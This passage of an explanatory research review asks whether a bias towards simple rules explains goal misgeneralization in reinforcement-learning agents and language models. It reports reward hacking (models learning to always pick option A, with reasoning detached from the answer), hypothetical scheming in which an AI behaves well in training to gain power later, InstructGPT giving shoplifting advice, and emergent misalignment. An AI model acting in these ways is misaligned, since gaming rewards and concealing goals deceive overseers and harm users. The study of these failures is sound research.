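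The simpler maze reproduced the original result. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over a red line, and a few had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel or both. An agent that relies on red can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on green can detect both objects, and they suggest that such agents are the ones that prefer the green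 line. If so, something other than the channel, possibly shape, must determine which object these agents choose.

On a plain black background, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in whether they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. However, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape.

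Simplicity can't explain which colour channel an agent uses, because a rule about red and a rule about green are equally long. The choice depends on the random seed. The textured backgrounds in the earlier runs may also have favoured one channel, since their colours were unevenly spread across the three.

In a further test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, then offered them a white gem and a yellow line. Only one capable agent strongly preferred the gem, which had the training colour. The researchers caution that their small mazes may be too uniform to teach agents anything general about colour or shape, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference.

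### Preferences across 298 agents

Brown and Young tested such preferences more systematically. Each training target combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained 298 agents on one or two targets in 8×8 mazes, some of which also held a distractor object that earned no reward. For the test they added a new target colour, green, and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes.

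Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between objects it had never seen together, but the agents mostly did. To show this, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. The predicted chance that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

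An object with a 200-point lead, for example, has a 76% chance of being chosen. The researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of those remaining pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But this varied with the shape. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

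To explain how training produces these preferences, Brown and Young proposed a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value depends on its features, and the higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to it. The model simulates training by raising the target's value until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data. Each feature also has a strength, a, which determines how quickly it gains value. If one ignores the interactions between features, a stage of training changes a feature's value by

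(1/τ − v) × a / A

where v is the target's value at the start of the stage and A is the total strength of its two features. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

The fitted ceiling is about 1.4. If an agent starts with all values at zero and trains on a red cross, the cross shape gains 1.4 × 8.9/13.4, or about 0.93. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red gains about 0.79, so a red cross already has that value when the second stage begins. Only 0.61 remains to be gained, and the cross shape's part of it is about 0.41. Brown and Young's real agents also valued crosses much less when they trained on a red diamond and then a red cross than when they trained on the red cross alone.

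With one set of 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%, so earlier goals clearly matter. The order of the stages matters less than the example might suggest, since a version that ignored order was correct in 87.10%. Order mattered a lot for some pairs of targets, but this small overall difference limits how much the order-of-learning reply can explain here.

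Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings about seeds, any single agent's preferences may be partly luck, so the averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents also used the same kind of image network, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape rather than colour.

### Which feature is the simple one?

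Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape, while Brown and Young's agents mostly preferred shape. If colour is simpler because the agent can read it from single pixels, a preference for simple features explains the first result but not the second, and if shape is simpler, the reverse holds. Calling colour simple in one maze and shape simple in the other would be circular, because it infers simplicity from the preferences that simplicity is supposed to explain.

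The strengths that Brown and Young fitted do not correspond to any obvious description length either. A cross is a plus turned by 45 degrees, so the two shapes should take about as many bits to describe, yet the cross was considerably stronger. Black is as easy to specify as red, but it was the weakest of the trained features because the maze walls were also black, so an agent that went towards black things would have walked into walls. A bias towards simple features can only favour a feature that predicts reward, and black on its own predicted reward badly.

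Salience explains more of these results than simplicity does. A thin line that disappears in half the images is a poor cue, and a yellow object gives the network two colour channels to learn from, while a red one gives it only one. But an explanation based on salience can become as circular as one based on simplicity if researchers infer salience from the agent's final choice. The strengths in Brown and Young's model partly avoid this problem, because constants fitted only to agents with one target also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

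A stricter test would first measure how quickly agents learn each feature on its own. Researchers could train some agents in mazes where only colour distinguishes the target from other objects and others in mazes where only shape does, and count the training steps each group needs. If agents trained with both features available then pursue the one that was learned faster alone, ease of learning would predict the goal. Comparing the step counts with description lengths chosen beforehand would show whether the feature learned faster is also the simpler one.

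## Keys, shields, trees and language models: other proxies for the intended goal

In the earlier mazes, the proxy goal was another way of picking out the rewarded place or object. A proxy can also be a step towards the intended goal, as in Langosco and colleagues' maze game Keys and Chests. The agent earns reward only for opening locked chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

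In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened.

### Simplicity or density

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned a simple goal, which is to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. But they suggest it learned this goal because of density, meaning that the agent succeeds at the proxy more often in training.

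"Collect keys" is no shorter than "open chests" as a statement of a goal. The intended goal is longer only when written as a policy, which is to collect keys until there are enough for the remaining chests and then open them. The learned policy leaves out the check for when to stop collecting keys. It is still not the shortest possible rule, since the agent had to visit chests to get any reward.

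The density explanation doesn't require this comparison of lengths. The agent must pick up a key for each chest it opens, so it collects keys at least as often as it opens chests. Picking up a key earns no reward, but the critic can learn that holding a key in a maze full of chests means reward is near. The actor then learns to pick up keys because doing so raises the critic's estimate.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and the reverse in distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing, compared with about 1% for the maze with cheese on a dish. An agent that collects too many keys can still open the chests afterwards, so it may lose little more than time, in which case each distinguishing level does little to discourage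 the proxy. The higher threshold therefore doesn't show that training favours the key proxy ten times as strongly as the maze proxy.

Rohin Shah and colleagues created a similar case, Monster Gridworld. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield instead. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and then on apples, since shields earn no points.

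Some agents were trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

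"Collect shields" is shorter than "collect shields while monsters exist, then collect apples". It is simpler only because it lacks the condition, since the agent receives apples, shields and monsters on separate grids and can recognize them equally easily. After the monsters disappeared, the agents' behaviour fell between always preferring shields and the intended strategy. A strict preference for short rules would have made them always prefer shields. Density fits an intermediate result more easily, since shields mattered in most of training but apples also brought reward.

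Comparing 25-step with 100-step training can't separate the two explanations, because longer episodes both reduce the share of time in which shields matter and add evidence against the proxy. A better experiment would replace every destroyed monster during training, so that they never run out, and vary how often the monsters attack. The short rule and the long rule would fit every version equally well, and their lengths would stay the same. The attack rate should therefore make no difference if simplicity is the cause, but if density is, agents trained under constant attack should hoard more shields in a monster-free test than agents trained under occasional attack.

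### Chopping first, restraint later

Another of Rohin Shah and colleagues' environments, Tree Gridworld, shows an agent moving from a shorter rule to a longer one. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, on a grid with room for ten trees. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the grid. When n trees remain, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

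The chance that a new tree appears at each time step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that chops the last tree will therefore probably wait a very long time for another.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it became more skilled, it chopped trees even when few were left, destroyed the forest in most copies of the environment and received almost no reward for a long period. It then learned not to chop when only one to three trees remained. Eventually it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

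The sustainable rule is the indiscriminate rule with a condition added, so it is longer in almost any encoding. The lengths are therefore easier to compare here than in most of the other experiments. The agent learned the shorter rule first, as one would expect if networks learn simple functions before complex ones.

An agent with no preference for simplicity would have learned the rules in the same order. Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that the early agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. Restraint became useful only once the agent was skilled enough to run out of trees.

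Penalizing the agent for each tree it chops when fewer than seven remain would make restraint advantageous from the start. If the agent still went through a phase of chopping indiscriminately, that would be evidence that the shorter rule is easier to learn. In the original version, the agent recovered only because trees could return. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct before it could learn the longer rule.

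### Following a partner and asking "What's 6?"

Researchers designed the games above to produce misgeneralization, but Rohin Shah and colleagues also found a case in an agent that others had built. This agent has to visit five places in a 3D world in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses it for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner sometimes shows the way, and if the expert disappears partway through, the agent continues from memory. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it even though it could observe the negative rewards, and did far worse than a random policy.

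"Follow the partner" is shorter than "follow the partner unless this brings penalties, and otherwise explore", but nobody measured the complexity of either policy. The partner's salience is also a strong rival explanation. The agent's training included an extra task of predicting where the partner was, which pushed the network to represent the partner's position whether or not following was the simpler rule. Varying the weight of this task would show how much it contributed to the agent's following.

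The next example involves no reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah's group prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues. In each, a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

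Here the proxy is not clearly simpler. The intended rule is to ask questions while any value is unknown, then answer. The proxy is the same, except that it always asks at least one question. In a programming language, the two rules differ in whether a loop checks its condition before or after the first pass, so they take about the same amount of code. "Ask two questions, then answer" would be simpler than either and fits all ten examples, but Gopher didn't follow it. A more obvious explanation is that the computer's first reply in every example was a question. Explanations based on how training moves through parameter space do not apply directly, because the prompt left Gopher's parameters unchanged.

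The group's last example is more doubtful. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative regardless of harm, which is a shorter rule than being informative only when that is harmless. However, OpenAI told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured such answers.

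### Either goal can result

Rohin Shah and colleagues do not offer simplicity as the explanation for these results. They write that training could produce either the intended goal or another one, and that their account "does not predict in advance" which it will be. They expect inductive biases to make one goal much more likely in practice, and hope that understanding these biases better will allow predictions.

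One of their hypothetical examples shows why misgeneralization does not require a simpler proxy. A flight-booking assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night flights that explain a user's past choices. The user dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant finds 1, −5 and 2, which fit the same choices but make expensive night flights attractive. Both solutions consist of three small numbers, so neither is noticeably simpler. The assistant fails because its data fit both solutions and its search happens to find the wrong one.

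The group also says that its examples reveal little about how common the failure is, since it designed many of them to produce it. The examples are also weak evidence that training favors simple proxies. Someone constructing an example needs a proxy that the agent will learn, and short rules such as "collect shields" are natural candidates, so many of the proxies would be simple even if training had no such bias.

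### From simple proxies to scheming

A more ambitious version of the simplicity argument concerns whether advanced AI will scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later for a goal of its own. Rohin Shah and colleagues note that a scheming AI and one with the intended goal could behave identically in training, so their account can't predict which will result. A bias towards simple goals would give a reason to expect scheming. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could produce the simplest of many goals, whereas an AI that follows the designers' wishes needs one particular and perhaps complicated goal.

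Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty whatever its goal is, so making honesty the goal only takes the extra parameters needed to point to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

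Whether this advantage is small depends on how simplicity is supposed to influence training. In the account Carlsmith finds most convincing, simple goals help by freeing parameters for other work, and saving 50 parameters would hardly matter. But if training reached solutions in proportion to the volume of parameter space they fill, and each extra bit halved that volume, a 50-bit advantage would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The estimate therefore counts against the first mechanism much more than the second.

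Carlsmith also points out that a strong preference for simplicity has an odd implication. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce it even in an AI that had only ever collected gold coins. The experiments so far show no sign of this, since the keys, shields and partners that agents pursued were all prominent in training. But the experiments are a weak test, because these agents had no broad knowledge of the world from which to draw an unrelated goal. One could reply that prominence in training makes a goal simpler for the network, but as Carlsmith notes, this would make the intended goal simpler too.

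A related argument counts goals instead of measuring their simplicity. It holds that more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Almost all the functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to the rest of the 100 million possible problems, yet such networks do generalize. The number of possibilities is little evidence of what training will produce unless one knows how likely training is to reach each of them.

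Commenters on the post answered that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings would predict generalization. This defends the counting argument by making it depend on a bias towards simplicity. Belrose and Pope also object to this version, warning, like Ebtekar and colleagues, that "simple" may be another word for "likely". They add that a simplicity bias should favour networks that give the same answer to every problem outside the training set, because a constant function is so simple.

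This last argument is weak. A network that answers 992 problems correctly and gives a constant answer to all others has to store the 992 answers, which takes far more bits than a rule for addition, so simplicity favours generalization here. A commenter made a similar point about CoinRun. Countless strange rules would fit the training levels in which the coin sometimes moves, but they seem more complicated than "get the coin", which is what the agents learned. The same bias that might favour a proxy in one training set can therefore favour the intended goal in another. Without a measurement of how simple the goals in question are, it gives no general reason to expect scheming.

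### Language models that learn to pick A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) reproduced the structure of CoinRun in language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and made option A correct in all 1,266 training questions. They trained ten models with up to 14 billion parameters on these questions with reinforcement learning, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

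Many models had learned to pick A. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. The same model got 67% right when it was trained on shuffled options. The models still had some ability to answer correctly. For the 3-billion-parameter version, a judge model found that in 66% of cases the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put this figure at 19%.

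Like running right in CoinRun, "pick A" uses no information from the input, so by almost any measure it is simpler than solving the problem. If training always selected the simplest rule that fits, every model should have learned to pick A. The larger Qwen2.5 models did not, and kept high accuracy on the shuffled test. Size alone does not explain this, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked A 94% of the time.

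The order of training is another possible explanation. The models had to give a letter without any reasoning in the first stage and before the reasoning in the second. Only in the third could they reason before answering. A model that couldn't solve the problems without writing out its reasoning would have done best to pick A early on, and could then have kept doing so. Larger models may have needed to do this less. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but running the experiment with reasoning before the answer from the start would test it.

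After another 200 steps of training on shuffled options, some models recovered their accuracy in maths but still picked A unusually often in other subjects. The rule "solve maths problems, but pick A elsewhere" is longer than either of the rules it combines, so a preference for short rules doesn't explain why a model would end up with it, but the persistence of earlier learning does.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

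Simplicity might also explain emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Be harmful" is a shorter rule than "be harmful about medicine", and both fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested 29 learning-rate schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. This result is consistent with some bias towards the broad solution, but it does not show that the bias is towards simplicity.

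Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, a pattern that a single broad rule such as "be harmful" would not predict. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data, for example from medical advice to code with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The rule "be harmful" is equally short in either format, so its length can't account for the drop.

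Li and colleagues also looked for a shared direction in the models' internal values that would represent misalignment in general. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the medical advice and insecure code directions was −0.04, or almost none. These results suggest that harmful behaviour spreads by similarity to the training data, though they did not measure the complexity of the broad and narrow solutions. Such findings can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment seemed to disappear after a few good examples, but that the apparent improvement was largely due to differences in response length.

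*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that in language models simplicity may sometimes favour the intended goal. A model that already has a clear concept of honesty might find "be honest" a simpler fit to human feedback than "be honest, except where the raters made mistakes", and so correct the mistakes. The paper offers this as a conjecture and cites experiments in which strong models outperformed the weaker models that taught them. The conjecture is most plausible for scattered errors, which take many bits to describe. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, "write more" is also a short rule, and a bias towards simplicity would do little to stop the model from learning it.
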